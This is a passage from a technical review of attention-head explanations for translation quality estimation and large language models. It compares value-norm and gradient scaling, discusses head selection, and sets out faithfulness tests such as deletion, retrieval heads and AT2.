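Here $h_{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, $\beta_\ell$ is the layer's weight, $\gamma_{\ell,h}$ is the head's weight, and $\lambda$ is a scale. The model learns all of these while training to predict sentence scores, so it needs no word labels.

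Rei and colleagues tried two ways of making each layer's head weights add up to 1. The "soft" version uses softmax, and the "sparse" version uses sparsemax, which can output exact zeros. For scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

Sparse head weights had already worked well in *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), which learns the weights so that explanations help train a second "student" model. When explanations could use heads from all layers, the students scored 0.82 with sparsemax and 0.73 with softmax. Sparsemax gave only a few heads a nonzero weight, including in quality estimation.

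Learned head weights might help identify which heads are worth using when no labels are available. But a weight measures only the head's direct contribution to the final mix. A head with a weight of zero can still affect the score by changing the vectors that later layers receive. The weight is also the same for every sentence, so it cannot change how a head ranks the words.

### Which change brought most of the gain?

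Rei and colleagues chose heads on one half of the validation data and compared these changes on the other half. The table shows the mean of AUC, average precision and recall at top-K. "Rated" refers to five language pairs with 0–100 quality ratings (direct assessments) and word labels taken from post-edits. "MQM" refers to three pairs in which experts marked the errors.

| Explanation | InfoXLM, rated | InfoXLM, MQM | RemBERT, rated | RemBERT, MQM |
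|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value norm | 0.562 | 0.510 | – | – |
| Gradient norm | 0.563 | 0.524 | 0.577 | 0.485 |
| Gradient norm, sparse Head Mix | 0.569 | 0.515 | 0.572 | 0.481 |
| Gradient norm, five heads | 0.588 | 0.563 | 0.598 | 0.525 |
| Gradient norm, five heads, soft Head Mix | 0.579 | 0.553 | 0.603 | 0.526 |
| Gradient norm, five heads, sparse Head Mix | 0.595 | 0.547 | 0.604 | 0.522 |

Averaging the five best heads brought most of the gain. With InfoXLM, it accounted for about three-quarters of the total improvement on both the rated pairs (0.025 of 0.033) and the MQM pairs (0.039 of 0.053). It also helped in all eight language pairs with both encoders.

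Rei and colleagues conclude that gradient scaling outperforms value-norm scaling on both kinds of data. But on the rated pairs the difference is only 0.001, and gradient scaling did worse on English-Japanese (0.495 compared with 0.510) and English-Marathi (0.417 compared with 0.428). The evidence is stronger on the MQM pairs, where gradient scaling did better in all three languages, by 0.007 to 0.024.

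Head Mix was less consistent. With InfoXLM, the sparse version raised the five-head average by 0.007 on the rated pairs but lowered it by 0.016 on the MQM pairs. With RemBERT, no version changed a mean by more than 0.006. Rei and colleagues still used validation labels to choose heads from the Head Mix models, so these results don't show whether the learned weights could replace the labels.

The comparison also lacks an average of five heads scaled by value norms. If that average scored about 0.588 and 0.563 with InfoXLM, gradients would be unnecessary once several heads are combined. Value norms also take less compute because they need no backward pass.

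### The official result

The submitted system averaged gradient-scaled explanations from several heads. *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2022) reports its recall at top-K on the test sets. HW-TSC, a team from Huawei's translation centre, was its main competitor.

| Language pair | Random | LIME | HW-TSC | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-Czech | 0.363 | 0.417 | 0.536 | 0.561 |
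| English-Japanese | 0.336 | 0.367 | 0.462 | 0.466 |
| English-Marathi | 0.167 | 0.194 | 0.280 | 0.317 |
| Khmer-English | 0.565 | 0.580 | 0.686 | 0.665 |
| Pashto-English | 0.614 | 0.615 | 0.715 | 0.672 |
| English-Yoruba | 0.144 | 0.111 | – | 0.234 |
| English-Russian (MQM) | 0.148 | 0.135 | 0.313 | 0.390 |
| English-German (MQM) | 0.124 | 0.074 | 0.252 | 0.365 |
| Chinese-English (MQM) | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.220 | 0.379 |

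CometKiwi came first in seven of the nine language pairs, although its only competitors in English-Yoruba were the two baselines. After a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons, CometKiwi won four pairs and HW-TSC won two, with no clear winner in the other three.

Rei and colleagues describe CometKiwi's overall recall of 0.486 as ten points above the second-best system. That figure is an average over the six language pairs without MQM labels, and the only other system with an average over all six was the organizers' LIME baseline, at 0.381. Without Yoruba, which HW-TSC did not enter, CometKiwi averaged 0.536 and HW-TSC 0.535.

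HW-TSC scored words by looking for those in the translation whose vectors had no close match in the source, much as Gringham had done in 2021. It used neither attention weights nor gradients. CometKiwi's clear advantage is on the MQM pairs, where it found about 1.2 to 1.7 times as many of the errors. Recall is high in Khmer and Pashto partly because errors are so common there that random scores find more than half of them.

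### Choosing heads without labels in the language

English-Yoruba is the best test of whether the method works in a new language. The organizers kept the pair secret until they released the test set, so teams had no Yoruba sentences with error labels for choosing heads. Rei and colleagues instead used the heads that were most often among the best for the other language pairs.

The resulting recall was 0.234, compared with 0.144 for random scores, so useful heads seem to carry over between languages to some extent, as they did between Romanian and Estonian in 2021. Besides the choice of heads, the score may be low because the quality model had no Yoruba training data and the annotators agreed only moderately on which words were wrong (a kappa of 0.38). The method still depends on word labels, though from other languages. Rei and colleagues suggest studying Head Mix weights as a way to choose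 heads, but did not choose the Yoruba heads that way.

### Explaining COMET and UniTE

*The Inside Story* applied gradient scaling to UniTE and COMET, two metrics that can also use a human reference translation. UniTE processes the texts together, so words in one can attend to words in another. COMET processes each text separately and then compares the results. Both attention methods average the five best heads, which makes this a fairer test of gradients than the comparison of single heads. Vector similarity scores each translation word by its closest match in the other text. The table gives the mean AUC over three language pairs with MQM labels.

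| Metric and input | Raw attention | Attention × gradient norm | Vector similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniTE, source | 0.620 | 0.660 | 0.604 |
| UniTE, reference | 0.653 | 0.684 | 0.653 |
| UniTE, source and reference | 0.659 | 0.693 | 0.646 |
| COMET | 0.608 | 0.669 | 0.679 |

Gradient scaling raised AUC by between 0.031 and 0.061 over raw attention, so gradients can still help after averaging. But value norms had produced similar gains over raw attention in most of the 2021 comparisons, and the two kinds of scaling differed little with CometKiwi. This suggests that gradients and value norms are roughly interchangeable for finding errors.

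Vector similarity, using the reference, was the best explainer for COMET. *The Inside Story* attributes this to the architecture, since attention in COMET never links the translation to another text. The paper also tested about 2,600 Chinese-English translations with errors inserted automatically, such as "Russia" in place of "Vietnam". COMET's explanations did poorly on wrong names, numbers and negations, and the paper suggests that the metric may be weak on such errors. The explainer may also have missed errors that COMET penalizes, because two country names can have similar vectors.

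An appendix gives some support for that possibility. Vector similarity found errors almost as well without using COMET, the metric it was supposed to explain. Its AUC was 0.679 with COMET's vectors and 0.664 with vectors from XLM-RoBERTa before any training on translation quality.

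## Does agreement with human error marks show that an explanation is faithful?

Agreement with human error marks is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, and it is even weaker when researchers have used such marks to choose the explanation. A faithful explanation of an accurate quality model should often highlight errors, but an explanation that has little to do with how the model reached its score can highlight them too.

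### The argument from accuracy

In *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, Fomicheva and colleagues hypothesize that successful quality models, like people, rely on translation errors to judge a sentence. They used this idea to find errors, and they proposed the task only as a test of plausibility. An argument for faithfulness has to go further:

1. People rate translations mainly by their errors.
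2. The model's scores agree with people's ratings, so the model responds to errors.
3. A faithful explanation of the model's scores therefore highlights errors.
4. This explanation highlights errors, so it is faithful.

Agreement with human error marks doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because unfaithful explanations may highlight errors too. In 2021, Gringham found many errors by comparing word vectors, without a trained quality model for an explanation to be faithful to.

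The argument can still work as a claim about probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a faithful explainer has a 60% chance of reaching an AUC of 0.75 on human marks and an unfaithful one has a 5% chance. Reaching 0.75 then multiplies the odds that an explainer is faithful by 12. This calculation assumes that nobody looked at the marks before choosing the explainer.

### Accurate models can use shortcuts

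The second step depends on how accurate the model is and on what makes it accurate. The 2021 XLM-RoBERTa model's scores account for about 77% of the variation in human ratings for Romanian-English and 57% for Estonian-English (the squared correlations). With this much variation unexplained, a model's scores could depend considerably on things other than errors.

Even what the model gets right may come from something that merely accompanies errors. For example, a model might lower its score whenever the source contains an unusual name, because translation systems often get such names wrong. An explainer that highlighted the names would match many human marks, and it would be faithful in the sense that the model did use the names. But the model would lower the score just as much for a correctly translated name, so a reader would be wrong to conclude that it had detected a mistake.

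Fomicheva and colleagues built an artificial task in which such shortcuts are much harder to use. They damaged half of the translations in 10,000 Spanish-English training pairs by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping random words. A model trained to identify the damaged sentences reached an F1 of 0.97. In its later layers, the planted errors received higher importance scores than other words, as the argument predicts. But the Spanish source words received very low scores, which suggests that the model mostly recognized damaged English without comparing it with the Spanish. So even a nearly perfect model may not detect errors the way a translator would. The importance scores came from the information bottleneck method, so the result is not direct evidence about attention.

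### A head may contain information that the score doesn't use

Layer 18 head 3 gives large weights to mistranslated words, but this doesn't show that the quality score depends on that head. XLM-RoBERTa learned to predict missing words before it was trained on translation quality, and a head that responds to words that don't fit their context could help with that earlier task.

Treviso and colleagues trained the model using adapters, which are small extra layers inserted into a pretrained network. Adapter training usually leaves the original matrices unchanged. If it did so here, training on quality ratings didn't alter the head's query, key and value matrices, although the adapters could change the vectors that reached them. A simple control would be to measure the same head's AUC in the original XLM-RoBERTa, but Treviso and colleagues don't report this comparison. If the AUC were nearly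 as high there, we could infer very little about the quality model from the head's agreement with human marks.

Treviso's thesis gives some evidence that quality models use the heads that find errors. In CometKiwi's Head Mix, heads with larger learned weights tended to have higher AUCs, with a positive rank correlation in all eight language pairs, from 0.21 for English-Japanese to 0.53 for Khmer-English. For the final 2022 submission, the team took the 64 heads with the largest weights and used word labels to choose five of them. Those heads at least contributed directly to the score, which the 2021 search did not require. But with correlations of this size, many heads could still find errors well and get little weight.

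### Choosing heads because they match the marks

Head selection also undermines the probability argument. If each unfaithful head has a 5% chance of reaching an AUC of 0.75, the chance that at least one of 100 independent heads reaches it is over 99%. A search over 384 heads, even partly dependent ones, would probably find one that reaches it even if no head were faithful, so finding one is little evidence that any head is faithful.

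Testing the chosen head on new sentences shows that the match wasn't luck, but not that the explanation is faithful. A head that responds to odd-looking words will match human marks on new sentences too, even if it doesn't affect the score. Treviso and colleagues describe attention weights as giving "plausible, but not always faithful" explanations.

### Why the explainer does worse on good translations

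Treviso and colleagues noticed that their best explainers did worse on Romanian-English translations that the model scored highly. They think this is probably because these translations contain few errors.

Part of the decline must come from the plotted metric, average precision. For a 20-word translation, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.48 if eight words are errors, but only 0.18 if one word is. An explainer could be equally good on both kinds of sentence and still score lower on those with fewer errors.

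AUC doesn't have this problem. In Fomicheva and colleagues' smaller model, raw attention's AUC for Romanian-English fell from 0.79 to 0.76 when they added the translations that people rated 70 or above. This implies an AUC of about 0.71 on those better translations. For Estonian-English, the same calculation gives about 0.58 on the better translations, compared with 0.65 on the worse ones. The decline on better translations therefore seems real, at least for raw attention in that model.

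An explanation can be faithful even if it agrees poorly with human error marks on good translations. If a translation has one small error and a score of 92, a faithful explanation should mostly highlight whatever made the score high. An explainer that still ranked the small error first would agree better with the annotators but might explain the score worse. Treviso and colleagues suggest making the explainer focus on words associated with low scores, for example by turning the prediction into a classification with a "bad" class. This could well improve agreement on good translations, but it would not show that the explanation had become more faithful.

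### When attention disagrees with people for a good reason

Research on translation models shows that an explanation can also match human marks poorly and still reflect something true about the model. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) trained a German-English transformer with six layers of four heads on 1.9 million sentence pairs. They compared its attention with human word alignments for 508 pairs, matching each English word to the German token that received the most attention just before the model produced that word.

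Even in the best layer, many matches were wrong. Three kinds of error, in which attention went to the final punctuation mark or the token that ends the sentence, made up 60.6% of the total. Ferrando and Costa-jussà wanted to know whether the model was really using the German sentence at those moments. They added a little random noise to the German word vectors, left the English words produced so far unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the next word $y_t$ varied over $N$ noisy copies:

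$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(P_n(y_t) - \bar{P}(y_t)\big)^2$$

Here $P_n$ is the probability with the $n$-th noisy copy and $\bar{P}$ is the average. A second measurement added noise to the English words instead.

In the main example, the model had produced "ladies and" and the next word was "gentlemen". The prediction depended heavily on the English words, and attention went mostly to the German end tokens. The end-of-sentence token had a value vector close to zero, so the head added almost nothing from the German sentence. Over the whole test set, more than half of the attention went to end tokens for 49.1% of adpositions, such as "of" and "by", compared with 6.8% of numbers. This makes sense, because context often determines a preposition but rarely a number.

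Human aligners would match "gentlemen" with a German word, so the model's attention counts as an error, even though it correctly shows that the model made little use of the German at that point. Poor agreement with human marks is therefore also only weak evidence *against* faithfulness.

The paper's full title claims that attention weights "largely explain model predictions", which is more than the evidence supports. The analysis relies mainly on one worked example and on correlations. Ferrando and Costa-jussà never changed the attention weights to see whether the predictions changed. The explanation also needs the value norms, since a heatmap of raw attention weights would suggest that a full stop or an end marker had produced "gentlemen".

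Their experiments also help show how much of the benefit of norms comes simply from discounting end tokens, which the earlier alignment results left open. The table compares their alignment error rates with Kobayashi and colleagues' results, which are in the first two rows.

| Method | Word just read | Word being produced |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 29.8 | 47.7 |
| Weights and norms | 25.0 | 41.4 |
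| Raw attention, ignoring end tokens | 23.5 | 39.3 |
| Raw attention, weighting heads by influence | 27.1 | 47.6 |
| Raw attention, both changes | 22.1 | 38.5 |

Ignoring the end tokens reduced errors more than norms did, so norms may not have improved the ranking of ordinary words much. The fourth row, which is relevant to head selection, gives more weight to heads whose value vectors have larger gradients with respect to the prediction, and it uses no human alignments. This moved the results for the word just read closer to human judgement, as we would expect if influential heads were also plausible, but it made almost no difference for the word being produced.

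### Deletion tests

Deleting the highest-ranked words and measuring the change in the output is a more direct test of faithfulness and needs no human marks. In the best recent comparison of raw and scaled attention, Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and educational web text. They ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the models predicted the text. In a second test, they removed the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little harm if the ranking is good.

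Using norms improved on raw attention in both tests. Dividing by the length of the layer's output helped slightly more, and accounting for direction helped most. The tests excluded attention sinks from removal, so norms must have helped with other tokens as well. However, zeroing the same vectors whose lengths the scaled scores include probably gives those scores an advantage over raw attention. Deleting the words from the text would be a more independent test.

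Word-deletion tests support gradients more clearly than norms. Chrysostomou and Aletras's tests on reviews are one example, and *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a gradient-based method on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This method did better than the other transformer explanation methods in tests that removed or restored words in order of importance.

*GLIMPSE* (2025) compares human attention maps with raw attention in models that process both images and text. It tests the human maps like any other explainer, by removing the image patches they rank highest. A lower deletion score means that the model lost confidence faster. With up to 30% of the patches removed, the score was 0.589 for human attention and 0.723 for raw attention, so the human maps better identified what the model depended on, even though people had no access to its computation. This supports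 the argument from accuracy, because human marks will look faithful if a model relies on the same evidence as people. *GLIMPSE* nevertheless warns that agreement with people doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

Deletion tests can also be unfair to some explainers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that when many words have similar scores, a little noise can change their order and therefore the result. Averaged attention often gives words similar scores, so small differences between explainers in these tests should be interpreted with some caution.

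None of these tests switches off attention heads that researchers selected for their ability to find errors. Deleting words can show that a ranking correctly identifies which words mattered to the model's output, but not that the head that produced the ranking affected that output.

### Choosing heads that help another model

*Learning to Scaffold* replaces human marks with a different criterion: an explanation is good if it helps a second model predict what the first one will do. The first model, called the teacher, is a quality estimation model built on XLM-RoBERTa Base. The second, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's scores and also to match the teacher's explanations. Its loss is

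$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$ measures the difference between their scores, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ measures the difference between their explanations, and $\beta$ sets how much the explanations count. The method then adjusts the weight of each attention head in the teacher's explanation so that the student predicts the teacher better on other examples. It repeats the two steps in turn without changing the teacher or using word labels.

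The middle columns give the correlation between the student's and teacher's scores for two sizes of training set. Each figure is the median of five students.

| Explanation given to the student | 2,100 examples | 4,200 examples | Source AUC | Translation AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.746 | 0.772 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.669 | 0.709 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.685 | 0.692 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
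| Attention, last layer | 0.749 | 0.772 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Attention, all heads | 0.812 | 0.819 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gradient norm | 0.807 | 0.854 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Attention, learned head weights | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The three explanations that helped students most also agreed best with human marks on translation words, so the two criteria are related, but only loosely. Integrated gradients matched the marks better than last-layer attention did, yet students given them did worse than students given no explanation. The head chosen with word labels had a translation AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the learned weights, so the heads that best match human marks are not simply the ones that help students most.

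Treviso checked this by correlating each head's learned weight with its AUC. For translation words, the correlations over all heads were between −0.11 and 0.08. Leaving out the first layer, where every head had received some weight, raised them to between 0.25 and 0.31 in five of the six language pairs. Treviso sees this as a promising way to find plausible heads without a manual search. But the correlations should be much higher if agreement with human error marks reliably showed which heads convey the teacher's behaviour.

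An explanation that helps a student isn't necessarily faithful either. One that highlights translation errors could help because errors are useful for predicting quality, even if the teacher relied on something else. The set-up may also favour attention, because the students' own explanations always came from attention.

### An experiment that could settle the question

For quality estimation, researchers could get the missing evidence by intervening on both the words and the heads. They could choose heads using half of the validation sentences, as the 2022 team did, and run the tests on the other half.

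The first test would mask the $k$ highest-scored words and measure the average change in the quality score over $N$ sentences:

$$D_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\hat{y}(x_n) - \hat{y}(x_n^{\setminus k})\big|$$

Here $x_n^{\setminus k}$ is sentence pair $n$ with those words masked. The comparison should include raw attention, attention scaled by norms and by gradients, norms alone, and random words. The random words should be about as rare as the selected ones, because otherwise the effect might come entirely from masking rare words. The comparison should also include the words that people marked, as *GLIMPSE* did with human attention. If masking those words has no more effect than masking random ones, the model probably isn't relying on errors.

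A second version should replace the wrong word with the translator's correction from the post-edited text, because masking an error doesn't correct it. If the model responds to the error, its score should then rise. This also avoids testing the model on sentences full of mask tokens.

*Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021) applies another useful check to translation models. It gives the model two source sentences with their translations and counts how often an explanation for one translation includes words from the other pair. The paper measures plausibility separately, using human word alignments. A similar test for quality estimation could add an unrelated sentence and its correct translation. If the score stays about the same, a faithful explainer should give the added words little importance.

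The head test would replace each selected head's output with its average over many sentences, which removes information about the current sentence. It would compare the effect with that of doing the same to many random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. If the selected heads supply the model with information about errors, replacing their outputs should raise the scores of bad translations and leave the scores of perfect ones almost unchanged.

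| | Selected heads matter more than random heads | Selected heads matter no more than random heads |
|---|---|---|
| **Top words matter more than random words** | The explanation identifies important words, and the heads probably help to produce the score | The explanation identifies important words, but the model may use them through other heads |
| **Top words matter no more than random words** | The heads affect the score, but the highlighted words don't explain how | The explanation may match human marks without explaining the score |

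A result in the right-hand column would need a follow-up test, because other heads may carry the same information. Voita and colleagues removed most of the encoder heads from a translation model with little loss in quality, so masking a few heads might have no effect even if the model normally uses them. Masking increasingly large groups of error-finding heads would show whether the model has backup heads.

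## Do value scaling and head selection work in large generative language models?

Both methods work to some extent in large generative language models, but the evidence is stronger for head selection. Multiplying attention weights by value norms usually gives a somewhat better ranking of the tokens a model needs than raw attention does, although one team tested it and kept raw attention. Researchers have selected heads using the model's own behaviour instead of human labels, and some have switched the selected heads off to check that they matter.

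A generative model writes one token at a time, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Averaging the columns of an attention matrix therefore favours the beginning of the text. Suppose every token in a 100-token text spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to. The first token gets all of its own attention, half of the second token's, a third of the third token's and so on, which averages 0.052. The last token gets a hundredth of its own attention and nothing from any other token, which averages 0.0001. The first token scores about 500 times as high, even though attention was spread evenly. To explain a generated sentence, it makes more sense to average only over the tokens of that sentence, since all of them can attend to the whole prompt.

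Large generative models also have more heads. Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards, has 1,024, and larger models have several thousand. Averaging them all can mix in many irrelevant heads, and searching so many for the best one makes it more likely that the chosen head scored well by chance.

### Attention sinks

In many heads, the first token of the text gets far more attention than any other, even when it carries no meaning. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) traces the effect to the angle between queries and keys. Before the softmax, a token's score depends on the product

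$$q_i \cdot k_j = \|q_i\| \, \|k_j\| \cos(q_i, k_j)$$

The first token's key vector is unusually short, which should limit its attention score, but the cosine between the query and that key is large enough to compensate. The first token's value vector is also short, like the separator token's in BERT.

*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured value vectors in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The value vector of the first token, the attention sink, was typically between 0.05 and 0.30 times as long as the median one in the same head. If a head gives the sink 60% of its attention and the other tokens' vectors all have the median length, scaling by vector length reduces the sink's share to between 7% and 31%.

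Scaling therefore corrects much of the distortion, but the sink sometimes still makes the largest contribution. Mudarisov and colleagues also sorted heads by the position that most often made the largest contribution. In the type they call Mixers, that position is the sink, and Mixers were the most common type in some of the models.

They found that the other tokens' value vectors have nearly the same length within a head. If so, scaling should mostly lower the sink's rank and leave the order of ordinary words almost unchanged. An explainer that already ignores the first token would gain little from scaling. However, a second sink often appears at the first full stop or line break, which may be inside the text that someone wants to explain.

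The direction of the sink's vector also matters slightly. Its cosine similarity with other tokens' vectors was typically between −0.1 and −0.2, while pairs without the sink had similarities of about 0.1 in Llama and Mistral and 0.4 in Gemma. The sink's vector therefore points slightly against the rest of the sum, which its norm doesn't capture.

A short value vector does not make the sink safe to remove. If we delete token 0, the softmax shares out its weight among the remaining tokens, and the head's output changes from $y$ to

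$$y' = \frac{y - \alpha_0 v_0}{1 - \alpha_0}$$

With $\alpha_0 = 0.6$ and $v_0$ close to zero, deleting the token and renormalizing the remaining weights makes the output about 2.5 times as long. The scaled score does not include this change in the weights, so for a sink it can be a very poor estimate of the effect of deleting the token.

### Deciding which tokens to keep

The best-developed use of value norms in these models is saving memory. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a "KV cache" to avoid recomputing them at each step. The cache grows with the text, and developers can shrink it by discarding the tokens that seem least important. Discarding tokens this way tests an importance score without human judgements of which words matter, because the model should still perform well if the score is good.

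Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, added norms to two earlier methods that used attention alone. H2O adds up all the attention a token has received so far, and Scissorhands counts only attention from a recent window. If $S_k$ is either total, the new score is

$$I_k = S_k \, \|v_k\|_1$$

The norm is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's coordinates, which worked better than the ordinary length. Guo and colleagues always kept the first few tokens because the scaled score would otherwise have discarded the attention sinks.

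They halved the cache and tested two models with 7 billion parameters on 16 long-text tasks, such as summarization and question answering. These are the averages of their published task scores.

| Model | Full cache | H2O | H2O × norm | Scissorhands | Scissorhands × norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.7 | 32.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 31.8 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

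Value norms improved results on 12 to 14 of the 16 tasks, depending on the model and method. On average, they recovered about half to three-quarters of the performance lost by halving the cache. The gains were uneven, with two tasks accounting for two-thirds of the improvement over H2O on Vicuna.

Guo and colleagues protected the first tokens, so demoting the main sink can't explain these gains. Value norms must have improved the ranking of other tokens, which is a little surprising if those tokens' value vectors have nearly the same length. Small differences in length may be enough, because only tokens near the cut-off need to change places.

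Later papers disagree on whether it is worthwhile to include values in the score alongside attention. *KVCompose* (2025) reports that value norms differ by a factor of up to about 100, but it tested norm-weighted scores and concluded that attention alone was reliable and simpler. *DepthKV* (2026) defines its token score both with and without norms. *SelKV* (July 2026) uses a value-aware score.

In many newer models, groups of heads share one set of keys and values. *SelKV* averages the scores within each group, then keeps a token if any group selects it, as long as there is room. A token that matters in only one group can therefore be kept, whereas averaging over all heads might have discarded it.

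These results measure the model's own performance, so they come closer to testing faithfulness than agreement with human marks does. But they only show which tokens a model can do without over a whole task, and don't explain why it wrote a particular word.

### Heads that copy the answer

For head selection, the most influential early result in these models came from a test with a known answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text (the "haystack") and asked the model a question that only this sentence answered. While the model wrote its answer, they checked which token each head attended to most. A head got credit for a token when its highest weight fell on that same token inside the needle. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copied, the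 head's retrieval score is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, their threshold for a "retrieval head", and 45% to 73% scored zero.

The method needs no annotators because the experimenters insert the needle themselves. It uses raw attention, but only the position of the highest weight. Wu and colleagues did not compare retrieval heads with averaged attention or value-scaled weights.

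The study of retrieval heads included the kind of test that is missing for the heads that find translation errors. It compared switching off retrieval heads with switching off the same number of random heads, using new needles that had played no part in the selection. With the top 50 retrieval heads off, about 5% of the total, every model's score fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads had a much smaller effect. Switching off retrieval heads also reduced F1 by 9.2% and 23.1% in two tests of a more realistic task, answering questions about recent news articles. It hardly affected performance on questions that the model could answer from memory.

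This is good evidence that the selected heads help to produce the answers. Such evidence is easier to get for copying than for translation quality, because in copying the attended token and the written token are the same.

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the same property may make the score miss heads that help with paraphrasing or reasoning, and cites evidence that heads chosen by copying carry over poorly to other domains. The paper therefore selects heads by the attention between the question and the context, using examples from realistic tasks. *DySCO* (2026) adopted these heads because they had worked well across subject areas and on several kinds of long-text reasoning.

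Heads selected in one model may not carry over to another. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between models derived from the same base model, even after further training on long texts or conversations. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, as we should expect, because head 5 in one model has no particular connection with head 5 in a separately trained model. Every model they tested had retrieval heads, but researchers have to find them again for each family.

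### Learning head weights from deletions

Selection treats a head as either useful or useless. A more general approach gives each head $h$ a weight $\theta_h$ and scores a piece of the input, $s$, by

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{h} \theta_h \, A_h(s)$$

where $A_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to $s$. *Citation Failure* (2025), which compares ways of getting a model to cite its sources, describes three choices of $\theta_h$. Averaging makes all the weights equal, selection gives equal weights to a chosen few heads and zero to the rest, and the third method learns the weights.

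That third method is AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, designed to predict what would happen if parts of the input were missing. It learns the weights as follows:

1. Let the model write a response to a prompt, and record how much attention each head gave to each prompt token, averaged over the tokens of a response sentence.
2. Hide each prompt token with a probability of one half, and measure the probability that the model would still write the same sentence. Do this 32 times with different random choices.
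3. Adjust the head weights so that the total score of the tokens left visible correlates as closely as possible with that probability (on a log-odds scale).

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 prompts, which required 64,000 runs of the model. The weights are then fixed, and scoring a new response requires no deletions.

AT2 was tested on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with news summaries and three question-answering datasets. It was also tested on a DeepSeek reasoning model, where it scored how much the model's intermediate "thoughts" influenced its final answer. One measure was how far the response's log-probability fell after the five highest-scored pieces of input were deleted. The other was how well the scores predicted the effects of many random deletions. Both measures are based on the model's behaviour rather than human judgements.

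AT2 consistently beat the baseline of raw attention averaged over all heads, and it also beat the gradient norm. Its closest competitor was a surrogate model, similar to LIME, that fits new scores for each response using 32 to 256 deletions. AT2 did about as well as the surrogate did with a substantial number of deletions, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did quite poorly.

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was given an American football report and asked how long a kicker's shortest field goal was. It replied that he had scored from 27, 21 and 25 yards. Averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while the head with the largest AT2 weight attended to clearly relevant text. *RCStat* (2025) gives a similar example with a different scoring method. In one layer, the best head picked out the correct number, while the average over heads also highlighted several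 unrelated words.

AT2 did about equally well whether it learned its weights from prompts for the task itself or from a general collection of instructions. This result also resolves the concern about selection bias. The weights are specific to each model, however, and the team's PyPI package offers separately learned weights for several popular models.

After training, scoring a response with AT2 took less than half the time of one run of the model, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights. The surrogate needs at least 32 runs per response to reach similar quality, so AT2 makes up for its 64,000 training runs after about 2,000 responses.

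Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten prompts. For questions that require facts from two passages among many irrelevant ones, they kept only the highest-scored passages and had the model answer again. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than choosing passages by averaged attention or by the surrogate with 32 deletions.

These results show that raw attention weights contain enough information for fairly faithful explanations, provided each head gets a suitable weight. The baselines didn't include an average of a few well-chosen heads, so the results don't show whether AT2 is better than that. The tests also didn't include value norms. A head's weight $\theta_h$ can compensate if all its value vectors are short, but it can't correct for one short vector within the head because it multiplies every token's attention by the same number. Using $\alpha_{ij}\|v_j\|$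 in place of $\alpha_{ij}$ would be an easy experiment.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. Adding up separate scores ignores interactions. For example, if two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one alone changes nothing. Attention also contributes to the probabilities of all the possible next words. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to words relevant to both, whichever it writes.

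### Ranking heads by gradients in translation

The most recent of these studies, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026), returns to translation. It examines words whose translation depends on an earlier sentence. For example, the English "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. The model counts as correct if it gives the correct translation a higher probability than versions with the wrong word.

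To find out whether a head could help, they forced it to give 99% of its attention at the ambiguous word to the word that resolves the ambiguity, and measured the change in accuracy. Doing this for every head and every relation between words takes thousands of evaluations, even for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They therefore used gradients to predict which changes would be worth testing. The loss that worked best overall was

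$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; p_{\text{wrong}} - p_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

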